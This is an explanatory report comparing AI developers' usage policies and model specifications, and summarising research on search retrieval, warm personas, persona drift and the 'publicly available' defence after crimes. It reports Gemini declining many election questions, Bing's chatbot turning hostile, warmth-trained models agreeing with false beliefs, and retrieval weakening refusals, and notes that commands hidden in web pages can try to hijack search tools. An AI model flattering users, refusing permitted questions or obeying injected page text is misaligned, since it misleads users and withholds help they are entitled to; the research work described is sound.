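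OpenAI used to set different rules for customers depending on the kind of product they were building. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that customers could not build tweet or Instagram post generators. Its early guidelines listed uses it would almost always approve and uses it would not. Developers had to submit each app and wait for approval. By June 2022, OpenAI had sorted apps into categories with separate requirements.

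In October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval of their apps and adopted what it called an "outcomes-based approach". Two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their apps. It brought back some rules for particular services in January 2024, then replaced them in October 2025 with a single set covering all its products. The current version took effect on 20 November 2026 and has no separate chapters for search tools, assistants or companions.

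The changelog gives no reason for the shift, but checking every app in advance would have been slow, and a developer's stated purpose is a poor guide to what users later do.

A usage policy sets rules for people, but some developers also publish a document that describes how the model itself should behave. OpenAI calls this document its Model Spec, and Anthropic calls it a constitution. Models sometimes depart from these documents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the 29 October 2026 edition of its Model Spec.

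### Who may change which rule

In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranked instructions at five levels. A higher level overrides a lower one:

- **Root** rules come only from OpenAI's Model Spec and the detailed policies within it, and nobody can switch them off. Most are prohibitions, for instance on helping to cause catastrophes or direct physical harm.
- **System** rules also come from OpenAI, but the company can vary them with the product or with the user's age.
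- **Developer** instructions come from businesses that build on the model. People who make custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, count as developers too.
- **User** instructions come from the person typing.
- **Guidelines** are defaults that the context alone can override. If a user asks for a realistic pirate, the model may swear without further permission.

A business can give the model a name, a personality and a narrow job, but it cannot override a root rule. OpenAI says it gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors. That argument is stronger for products that refuse too often than for products that flatter people, since users may enjoy the flattery and stay.

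Web search adds text from strangers to the model's input. By default, fetched pages have no authority, so the model should treat a command hidden in a web page as part of the page's content rather than follow it. OpenAI later allowed some exceptions, where following such text fits what the user wants. The default protects a search tool from hijacking, but it would not necessarily have stopped Bing's chatbot from threatening Marvin von Hagen, because his posts contained no commands, only material the chatbot could respond to with hostility.

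The newest edition of OpenAI's Model Spec is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous text and found the order of authority essentially unchanged. But OpenAI now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". According to the release note copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the new name reflects a broader range of uses.

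Who runs the product matters more. For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI also promised easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, openness about the important rules, and no personalisation that overrides any rule ranked above a guideline. It encouraged but did not require businesses building on its models to do the same, and Mowshowitz found this part of the text unchanged in 2026. A companion app built on an OpenAI model may therefore offer its users less protection than ChatGPT, even if people use both in the same way.

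Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, similarly lets "operators", the businesses that build on Claude, narrow its tasks or have it play a character with another name. Operators cannot remove some protections for users. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should still point to emergency services or give basic safety information, and it should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its own Claude apps, but these do not apply to operators' products.

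System prompts also let a developer change how a product talks without retraining the model. In January 2026, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing its system prompt, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. Users could already adjust its warmth and emoji use in a menu. An assistant can talk much like a companion while its name and usage policy stay the same.

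### Rules that hold on every product

OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules on all five matters covered here and apply them across their products. The table compares OpenAI's November 2026 policy with the Anthropic usage policy that took effect in September 2025.

| Matter | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | No tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved | A qualified professional must review advice given to consumers, and the business must disclose its use of AI |
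| Elections | No campaigning, lobbying, election interference or discouraging people from voting | No deception about elections and no personalised targeting of voters |
| Self-harm | No promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | No promoting or facilitating suicide or self-harm |
| Sexual or romantic role-play | No sexual role-play involving minors; no clause on romance between adults and a chatbot | No sexually explicit content, including erotic chat |
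| Private facts about people | No collecting, profiling or distributing private information without authorisation | No sharing of personal information without consent |

The two companies' policies differ most on sexual content. A business cannot build an erotic companion on Claude, however it labels the product. On the other four matters the policies are similar, and the differences between products come from the rules for particular features.

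### Medical questions

OpenAI's rule on licensed advice applies to people who build or offer tools for others. Someone who asks ChatGPT about wine and sleeping tablets breaks no rule, but a company that sells the same model as a replacement for a doctor probably does. OpenAI also forbids customers to state or imply that the AI has professional credentials. This could apply to a companion that plays a therapist, although a developer might argue that everyone understands it as fiction. By early 2025, Character.AI, a service for creating and talking to characters, was warning users not to rely for professional advice on characters whose names included words like "doctor" or "therapist".

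A product's purpose can also determine which sources the model searches. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI began offering businesses healthcare versions of its models, according to Releasebot. With web search turned on, these versions can search a separate index of medical evidence and cite what they find. But OpenAI tells customers that they do not replace professional judgement.

OpenAI goes further with GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a life sciences model. It limits access to organisations and users it has approved, and does not offer the model in ordinary chat. Here the stated purpose does make a difference, because OpenAI checks who the customer is before granting access.

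Google has withdrawn written answers for particular medical queries. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for factors such as the patient's age and sex. A seriously ill person could have concluded that their results were fine. Google then stopped showing Overviews for the exact queries the newspaper had named but kept the ordinary links, so it evidently considered the written answer the problem rather than the topic. The Guardian found that slightly different wordings still produced Overviews, so the fix did little for people who phrased the question in their own way.

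### Elections

Before the 2024 elections, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering many questions about candidates and voting. Gemini replied that it was still learning how to answer and suggested trying Google Search. It still declined many political questions in early 2025. Google applied a stricter rule to its assistant than to its search results, although both could draw on the same web pages. Gemini users lost the convenience of a direct answer but could find the same information, and perhaps the same mistakes, through Search.

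Other developers redirected people more narrowly. In 2024, when Americans asked ChatGPT how or where to vote, OpenAI had it refer them to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials. That August, five of those officials complained that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had spread false information about ballot deadlines. xAI then placed a link to Vote.gov, a government site, ahead of Grok's replies to questions about the election.

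Perplexity, which sells AI answers as a form of search, opened a page about the American election a few days before the vote, with AI-written summaries about candidates and live results from the Associated Press. Google held back AI answers about the election. Both companies say they help people find information, so the "search" label cannot explain the difference. Google had more to lose from a mistake and had an established search engine to send people to.

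All these measures concern what a chatbot tells voters, whereas the rule in OpenAI's usage policy mainly concerns what campaigns do with the model. That rule applies equally to a search tool and a companion. Under the new Model Spec, Constantin reports, the model may take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

### Self-harm

None of these developers permits its product to encourage suicide, but the products differ in what they do instead. Google's AI Mode, as described earlier, aims to fall back on links. Since late 2024, Character.AI has shown a pop-up with a crisis line when a user types certain phrases. ChatGPT continues the conversation, so OpenAI has had to train the model how to respond.

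In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI reported in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that an update to ChatGPT's default model had cut replies that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI measured it against its own standard, and the percentage does not show how many bad replies remained. The company also began testing models for emotional reliance, a risk more often associated with companions than with search tools.

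That month OpenAI widened the self-harm section of the Model Spec to cover signs of delusion and mania. The model should acknowledge a person's feelings without confirming baseless beliefs. OpenAI also added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model, even if the user sees the assistant as a companion. This is one of the few rules in these documents that explicitly depend on how a product is used rather than how it is labeled.

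### Private facts about named people

A search tool can harm someone's privacy by gathering facts scattered across the web. A home address, a workplace and a daily running route may each be easy to find, but together they help a stalker. In all products, OpenAI forbids attempts to aggregate private or sensitive information about people without their authorisation. Public posts are a harder case. When Bing's chatbot looked up von Hagen, it used what von Hagen had published, and a ban on collecting private information would hardly have covered that search.

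Products with a memory create a different risk, because they may reveal what the user once told them. OpenAI addressed this in October 2026 with a principle it calls "contextual integrity", which says that information that belongs in a private reply may not belong in an email. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the Model Spec's example of a woman who has told the model she is pregnant. If she later asks for a message to her colleagues, the draft must not mention or hint at her pregnancy.

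Before using a memory, the model should also weigh the benefit against the chance that the information is out of date or that the model has misread it. These rules make sense for an assistant that writes to other people on the user's behalf, but much of a companion's appeal is that it remembers. The person whose privacy is at stake may also be someone the user often complains about to the companion.

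Mowshowitz noticed that when OpenAI explains what root rules are for, it now emphasizes private personal information more and physical harm less. He considers this a bad change but says most of the key elements remain.

### What happened to the ban on romantic GPTs

When OpenAI opened a store for custom GPTs in January 2024, it banned those "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship". Within days, the news site Quartz found several "girlfriend" bots in the store. The ban depended on a GPT's declared purpose, which made the obvious cases easy to describe but did not cover an ordinary GPT that a user had persuaded to act as a romantic companion.

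The ban no longer appears in OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI probably removed it in October 2025, when it replaced its service-specific rules with universal ones. The policies now contain no general ban on building romantic companions for adults, but developers must still follow the other rules, such as those on deceit and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. OpenAI has moved the restriction from the product to the model's behaviour. A romantic character may be acceptable, but under the section on real-world ties it should not discourage the user from seeing friends.

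The rules have become stricter for minors. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec. The model should refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play, and OpenAI's *updating model spec with teen protections* lists romantic role-play among the areas that need extra care. ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens* describes a stricter rule that bans first-person romantic or sexual role-play even when the request is fictional, historical or educational. Under that rule, ChatGPT could discuss *Romeo and Juliet* with a teenager but could not play Romeo in a romantic scene with them.

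OpenAI added guidance on relationships with teenagers in August 2026. The November 2026 usage policy also forbids customers to expose minors to sexual content or offer them sexual or violent role-play. Applying these rules requires knowing who is a minor. When OpenAI announced the teen principles, it described protections for people who gave an age under 18 when they signed up and for accounts with parental controls. A 15-year-old who claims to be 20 could get around the first protection.

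Companies that sell companions have made very different choices. In July 2025, xAI introduced Ani, an animated companion in the Grok app. Ani's instructions, which soon became public, told the model to act as a jealous girlfriend in a codependent relationship with the user. OpenAI's rule on real-world ties is almost exactly the opposite. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. These companies were not applying a shared idea of what a companion may do, so users can infer very little about a product's rules from the word "companion".

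### One question under three system prompts

Suppose a distressed adult writes, "I can't do this any more. How many of these painkillers would it take?" In this invented example, three businesses have built products on the same OpenAI model, each with its own system prompt. The replies follow from OpenAI's rules as described above.

The first business runs a search tool. It instructs the model to answer only from retrieved pages, in under 80 words, with links and no small talk. The search may well return a page that states a dangerous dose. But OpenAI requires models to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely, including requests for self-harm instructions, and an order to stick to the sources does not change that. The model should leave out the dose, express concern in a sentence or two, and link to a crisis line and the emergency services. The 80-word limit still applies, so the reply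 would be brief and perhaps rather cold.

The second business offers a general assistant, and its prompt asks only for helpful and friendly replies, so the model can respond to the first sentence as well as the second. It should acknowledge the distress, withhold the dose, ask whether the person is in immediate danger and encourage them to contact someone nearby. Anthropic's published prompt for its own Claude apps in late 2025 called for much the same response. If someone in distress asked for information they could use to harm themselves, Claude was to address the distress and not supply the information.

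In the third product, the model plays Leo, an affectionate boyfriend. The prompt forbids it to break character and instructs it to act sad when the user wants to leave. The model may keep the name and the affectionate voice, because a developer is entitled to choose those, but it may not follow the other two instructions if they would keep the user from getting help. It should urge the user to call a crisis line or a friend now, and it should not make them feel guilty for ending the conversation. If staying in character would stop the user from taking that advice seriously, the model should drop the character.

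The system prompt changes the replies' length and tone, and whether they include a follow-up question, but none of the three contains the dose, which is the most dangerous detail. Those differences may matter a good deal to someone in a crisis. The companion might be the most persuasive of the three because the user trusts Leo, and it would also do the most damage if the model followed its prompt exactly.

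Under Google's approach to its search tool AI Mode, a user in danger would ideally see crisis information and links instead of a written answer. This avoids a badly worded message, but it depends on the system recognising the danger from a single query.

### Should a rule depend on what the product is for?

The best argument for rules that depend on context is that people with very different needs can ask the same question. Someone who asks how many painkillers are dangerous may be suicidal, or may be a parent whose toddler has opened the bottle and who needs an answer at once. A hospital pharmacist may ask every day. A developer that wrote one rule for all of them would have to refuse the pharmacist or take a risk with the suicidal user. A business that serves only hospitals can tell the model who its users are, and the model can then answer more fully.

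Products also differ in what they can offer when they withhold an answer. A search tool can still show good links, so the user loses little when it is cautious. A companion has no links to offer, so its rules need more detail. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that no set of instructions can cover every situation, so models need judgement as well as rules.

However, people do not always use a product for its stated purpose, as some users of Bing's chatbot and of Claude have shown. If the stricter rules applied only to products sold as companions, they would not cover people who treat a search tool or an assistant as one. Developers would also have a reason to choose the label with the lightest rules.

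A stated purpose can also be false. OpenAI concedes that when a business uses its model, the model cannot determine whether there is a separate end user. A system prompt describing a hospital service looks the same whether a hospital or a teenager wrote it. The approval process for GPT-6 Rosalind Research avoids this problem because OpenAI checks the customer outside the conversation. Such checks are slow and expensive, which is presumably why OpenAI reserves them for a few models and no longer reviews every app.

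The objection is strongest for self-harm and emotional reliance, where the danger comes from what a user is going through rather than the product's purpose. For these, it is better to have a rule that applies on every product and depends on the conversation. A product's stated purpose can reasonably justify a permission, such as giving fuller medical detail, if somebody has verified it, but it is a poor reason to remove a protection.

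Rules that depend on how a product is being used work only if the model can detect that use. A single question about painkillers may reveal nothing about the person asking. In a long conversation, early signs may disappear from the model's input. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long to process, OpenAI shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. A remark about suicide from three hours earlier may be removed, and the user may not know which parts of the conversation remain.

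## Experiments on search access and warm personas

Search access or a warm manner can change what a model writes even when its developer's rules stay the same. In most retrieval experiments, models answered harmful requests more often when they had documents to work from. Models trained to sound warmer made more factual errors and agreed with false beliefs more often, though researchers in a later study dispute that warmth was the cause.

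### Harmful questions with and without documents

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered from its training alone, and then again with the five Wikipedia passages that best matched the question, a setup called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Another model judged whether the answers were safe.

With the passages, eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe answers. The rate for Meta's Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and its unsafe answers spread from 7 of the 16 risk categories to all 16. Yet few of the passages were dangerous in themselves. Only 5.3% of the sets contained anything that two judging models both considered harmful. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for five of the models:

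| Model | No passages | Passages judged safe | Passages judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety hardly changed when the passages were safe, even though it was the best of the eleven models at answering harmless questions from documents. Search access therefore does not have to make a model unsafe. Gemma-7B also looks safe, but mainly because it used documents badly. It refused to answer 22.2% of the harmless questions whose answers were in the passages.

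*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini without retrieval, with Wikipedia and with the open web. The study used about 1,400 prompts, of which 450 were harmful requests and the rest tested for social bias. On one set of 250 harmful tasks, GPT-4o-mini refused 75% without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia, and 57% or 63% with the web, depending on the software that ran the search.

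A drop in refusals overstates the harm, because a model can respond to a harmful request without helping. On the other 200 harmful prompts, GPT-4o-mini's refusals fell from 96% to between 85% and 89%, but its average safety score fell only from 4.93 to about 4.75 out of 5, so many of the new answers were probably harmless.

The bias results are harder to interpret because the prompts included questions such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. A search tool that answers with employment statistics could lose marks for repeating a stereotype.

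On 250 harmless prompts, web access made no significant difference to the safety of the one model that Yu and colleagues tested. Retrieval also raised the average accuracy score from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5 on questions that Wikipedia could answer. A company that tests its search tool only on ordinary questions would therefore see more accurate answers and no sign that search can make the model less safe.

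### Why documents might weaken refusals

An and colleagues suspect that safety tuning is partly to blame. Developers do most of this tuning on questions without retrieved text. A search tool gives the model the same question with several passages and an instruction to answer from them, which is unlike the examples from which it learned to refuse.

Yu and colleagues suggest a second explanation, that retrieved text may shift the model from judging a request to putting together the information it receives. An and colleagues found answers consistent with this, including one in which the model used a passage on why people deny climate change, and how to counter them, to write a speech promoting denial. Models also added harmful details from their own training, even when instructed to use only the documents.

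The instructions that come with a search tool may also matter. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) starts from the finding that models acting as agents, meaning systems that can use tools, may carry out harmful requests they would refuse in a chat. It measures the activity inside the model associated with refusal to find out which part of an agent's input weakens that activity. The title suggests that the tool descriptions may be responsible. If so, the description of a search tool might make a model less cautious even before it fetches a page.

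The length of the input is a less likely cause. For *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five open models 346 harmful questions with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random documents on harmless subjects. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 6.4% of the questions with no documents, 41.3% when one of the documents contained the answer, 4.3% when the documents were only on the same topic, and 0.3% when they were random.

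All five models gave unsafe answers most often when the documents contained the answer, and least often when the documents were random. Documents that were on topic but lacked the answer made a clear difference only for Qwen-2.5-7B, which sometimes noted that the information was missing and then supplied it from its training.

This contradicts Yu and colleagues, who concluded that the effect hardly depends on what the documents contain. It also conflicts with An and colleagues' finding that safe passages raised the risk in most models. The disagreement may be partly because the studies used different models. It may also be because An and colleagues asked judges whether a passage was harmful, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser removed the document with the answer. A judge might well rate a historical account of an attack as safe even though it contains the detail the user wants.

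Models given random documents often declined only because the documents did not cover the subject, so their low rate does not mean that they had good safeguards. Such a refusal protects nobody once the search improves, and it lacks the warning or offer of help that a model might give when it refuses on principle.

### Training a model to search safely

Some systems, like ChatGPT, leave it to the model when to search and what to look for. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, tested such systems on 1,732 harmful prompts from three collections. On one collection of 313, Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful answers as follows:

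| Version of Qwen-2.5-7B | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| No search | 14.3% |
| Search results always supplied | 51.0% |
| Model decides whether to search | 27.3% |
| Same, after training for accurate answers | 36.3% |
| Same, after training for accuracy and safety together | 0.2% |

The version that always received search results did worst, probably because it could not leave a bad question unsearched. Training for accuracy alone made the model search more often and more dangerously. The larger Qwen-2.5-14B was an exception, since letting it decide whether to search changed its rate only from 8.8% to 7.9% on the same prompts.

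The last row of the table is good evidence that the problem lies in how developers train the model. The safety training, which also rewarded harmless search queries, cut harmful answers by more than 90% in all three collections without reducing accuracy on ordinary trivia questions. Much of the improvement came from searching less. On the 313 prompts, the share of answers that involved a search fell from 68.6% to 4.9%. Removing unsafe documents from the search results barely helped a model trained only for accuracy, which still gave harmful answers 35.2% of the time.

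### Harmless questions and unreliable pages

Search can also mislead a model when the user's request is harmless. In a separate paper also called *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked a small model 1,000 health questions with and without search. Search changed its yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment because of anecdotes or poor websites. In a large sample of searches, 4.3% of the top results came from content farms or similar sites.

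They then wrote 300 harmless queries and added one unreliable, model-generated page to the real search results for each. They counted how often 17 models passed on the misinformation, hidden advertising or other bad content. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 90.5% of trials when it received the results of a single search. The figure fell to 77.8% when the model could search up to three times, and to 57.4% in a "deep research" system that checks its own progress and searches again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 4.6% of trials when it could choose its own searches.

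A company can therefore reduce this risk through its choice of model and the way it organises the search. A general warning in the prompt about unreliable websites did little, but a filter that removed suspicious pages cut the failures by about half. Dong and colleagues say their rates are not estimates of how often real products fail. Every trial included a bad page, and they kept only test cases that had already fooled a weaker model. They do cite a real failure, in which a developer lost about $2,500 after using code that ChatGPT had taken from a scam page.

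### Warmth, errors and agreement

The best-known experiment relevant to companions comes from the Oxford Internet Institute. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the replies to sound like a close and caring friend while keeping the facts. They then trained five models on the new replies, from the small Llama-8B to GPT-4o itself.

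The warm models and the originals answered 1,625 questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The abstract gives a larger figure of 10 to 30 points, which does not represent the average effect.

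The gap in error rates grew to 11.9 percentage points when the user also wrote that they were sad. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. Someone who confides in a companion is more likely to write such messages than someone who types keywords into a search box.

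Warmth training did not make the models refuse fewer harmful requests. It seems to affect different behaviour from retrieval, which lowered refusals but improved accuracy. A company that checked only whether its companion refused dangerous requests could miss the errors that warmth training introduced.

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. Using system prompts to request warmth, without any training, had a weaker and less consistent effect. The first version of the paper was titled *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), but the published title says only that such training "can" reduce accuracy.

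Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data caused these declines. They trained three models on 15,870 ChatGPT conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. Training on the original replies hurt performance at least as much as training on the warm ones. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, lost 9 points on a test of common misconceptions with either version. In mathematics, it lost 14 points after training on the original replies but gained 2 after training on the warm ones.

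This is a serious objection, but it does not explain why cold training was harmless in the Oxford experiment. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and at least two of their three models were much smaller than those in the cold-style test. Both differences may have made side effects more likely.

Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set that matched the test subjects, which avoided most of the damage. They made one version with only warm replies and another in which the tone varied with the subject, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, all three models scored lower when trained on the warm version than on the varied one (27% against 42% for Llama). The test has only 125 questions, and with the larger training set, training on warm replies had led to higher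 scores than training on the original ones. Still, a developer who wants a warm companion has reason to vary the tone with the subject.

Newer models still have trouble combining honesty with sympathy. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in 500 conversations. With an ordinary system prompt, the models often told users what they wanted to hear and were rarely too cold. A prompt that put accuracy first reduced this flattery in all eight, but seven of them then failed significantly more often to give users warranted support. A few lines of instructions can therefore change whether the same model flatters users like an over-friendly companion or withholds support like an unfeeling reference tool.

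### How a persona drifts

A model can also change its manner during a conversation without any new instructions. Researchers call a gradual move away from the developer's intended character *persona drift*. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which Llama-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity that separates a model's usual assistant character from other characters it can play. The researchers then had GPT-5 act as the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each type of subject, and used the pattern to measure how far the model drifted from its assistant character.

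The model stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding and writing. It moved much further away when the simulated user talked through emotional problems, or discussed philosophy and whether AI is aware of itself, even though nobody was trying to break the model's safeguards. The subject therefore matters as well as the number of turns, which may be why Microsoft both shortened Sydney's conversations and stopped it from discussing its feelings.

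The same drift could affect a search tool or an assistant if a user talks to it as people talk to a companion. But the measurement is of the model's internal state, and a model that has drifted from its assistant character may still reply kindly and sensibly. A simulated user may also push a conversation further in one direction than most people would.

### From test prompts to real products

The retrieval experiments mostly tested models without the other safeguards companies can add, such as filters on questions, sources and answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models, because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Dong and colleagues left out finished search products because they needed to insert a page into the results. Their figures therefore do not measure how often products such as Google's AI Mode would give a harmful answer, since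 Google may withhold the written answer.

Yu and colleagues tested one commercial product, OpenAI's Operator, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. It refused 79% of a set of harmful prompts, compared with 97% for a model without tools. This suggests that a company's own safeguards do not always raise the refusal rate of a product with tools to that of a model without them, although differences between the underlying models may explain part of the gap.

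The percentages also depend on which judge scores the answers. The three automated judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of the same set of answers as unsafe, and often disagreed about which ones. They largely agreed on the differences between conditions, so those comparisons are more reliable than any single rate. Most of the test sets contain only harmful requests, so the rates don't measure how many ordinary users would see an unsafe answer.

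The experiments on warmth could overstate or understate its effect in real products. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that messages combining sadness, a personal disclosure and a factual question may be rare, and that large companies may have better training methods. But a companion app may train on far more intimate conversations than they did, and they expect many makers of such apps to use simple methods like their own. Large companies have had trouble too. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality over concerns that it made the model too eager to agree.

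## The argument that the information is already public

When researchers count unsafe answers, they judge the text, not whether the user could have found the same facts with an ordinary search. Developers often do consider this, both when they decide whether a model is safe to release and when they have to explain its part in a crime. They argue that the information was already on the web and the model only passed it on, which treats an assistant much like a search tool.

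### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone can find the information with an ordinary web search.
2. Repeating information that anyone can find adds no risk.
3. The model may therefore give it to the user.
4. The company is therefore not to blame for what the user does with it.

A reader can usually check whether information is public, though "public" covers both a fact at the top of a results page and a detail buried in a specialist journal. The claim that repeating public information adds no risk is much harder to defend. Even if it is true, the company might still be to blame, for instance if the user had said they were planning a crime and the model kept helping.

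### Web search as a baseline for danger

Safety researchers call the increase in what people can do with access to AI "uplift", according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Before releasing a model, developers want to know how much uplift it would give someone who intends harm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) defines material uplift as the increase in an attacker's capability beyond what public tools such as internet search, open literature and forums allow. By this definition, a model that only recites a textbook would score close to zero, even if the text looks alarming.

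Without such a baseline, a developer would have to withhold much of what is in an encyclopaedia. OpenAI included a similar idea in the first edition of its Model Spec in 2024. OpenAI banned instructions for making weapons of mass destruction, but by default the model could give information that had other reasonable uses or was "generally easy to find online", as quoted by The Verge Today. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI warned that a model might cause harm simply by following instructions, for example by giving advice that helps a user carry out a violent act.

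A developer that measures uplift tests whether its model adds anything to search, instead of assuming that public information is harmless. The model may add something, as Amazon found in one of four fields. A company that defends an answer by pointing out that the facts were online has skipped this test.

The web search baseline is also changing. Google now puts AI answers above its links, so ordinary search already includes some of the help that developers are trying to measure. Some developers also now compare their model with another model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Beam's developer concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but acknowledged that the trial was small and its result was not statistically significant.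 Comparing two models can show which one helps more, but it doesn't measure how much either adds to search. If every developer compared its new model only with the previous one, each improvement could look small while the total gain over web search kept growing.

### OpenAI's statements after Las Vegas and Florida State

On 7 January 2025, police in Las Vegas said that Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier, had used ChatGPT to help plan the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel. Fortune (2025) reported that Livelsberger had shot himself just before the truck blew up. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and buying fireworks legally, among other things.

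Asked about these questions, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that the information ChatGPT gave was "already publicly available on the internet", and that the chatbot had also warned against doing anything harmful or illegal, according to a news report copied in the AI Incident Database.

OpenAI used the argument again after the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, in which two people died. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with murder. On 21 April 2026, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI spokesperson Kate Waters replied that ChatGPT had given "factual responses", using "information that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet", and that it "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe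 into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*).

On 11 May 2026 another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, repeated the statement word for word, according to Fortune (2026). Pusateri was responding to a lawsuit by Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was one of the two people killed.

Both statements also make a claim about ChatGPT's behavior: that it gave warnings in one case and did not encourage anything illegal in the other. Neither claim would be needed if public availability settled the matter. Waters also called ChatGPT a "general-purpose tool" and said that OpenAI was working on safeguards to "detect harmful intent", according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Such safeguards are useful only if the right answer to a question can depend on how the user intends to use it.

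In the *Complaint* (2026), Joshi describes exchanges quite unlike a search. She alleges that Ikner had hundreds of conversations with ChatGPT, and that it flattered him, helped with his homework, and discussed past school shootings and his loneliness with him. It also allegedly identified guns from photos he uploaded, explained how to use them, and told him when the student union was busiest. Joshi argues that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to work "more complexly than simple internet searches" and to keep users talking.

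These are allegations, and some details favour OpenAI. ChatGPT advised Ikner to see a therapist and twice referred him to a suicide hotline. Its replies about the campus, as Joshi quotes them, are factual in tone, so the claim that it encouraged him depends largely on its friendly relationship with him.

In *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, the journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2026) makes a fuller case for the defence than OpenAI's spokespeople did. She argues that a basic internet search would have given Ikner all the same information and that he would have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. People ask when a campus is crowded, how a gun works or what past shootings had in common for many harmless reasons. If ChatGPT refused such questions, many of these people would lose a useful answer, while a determined criminal would look elsewhere. If OpenAI reported such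 questions, the police would waste time on useless tips and might harm innocent people.

This is a good argument against refusing to discuss whole subjects. It is less convincing for a long conversation with one person, where a model can do more than provide facts.

### What a model can add to public facts

Suppose someone wants to rebuild an old motorcycle engine. The manual, the parts lists and years of forum advice are online. With a search engine, they have to learn what the parts are called, choose between contradictory instructions, put the steps in order and work out why the engine still won't start. A model can help with all of this, starting from a photo and a vague description. Even if every fact in its replies is public, someone who would have given up might now finish the job.

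Gupta and colleagues warn that a model may reduce the time, skill, judgement or tacit knowledge someone needs to turn scattered information into a plan. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people usually pick up through practice or from a teacher. Combining facts can also create a new danger, as in the earlier stalker example.

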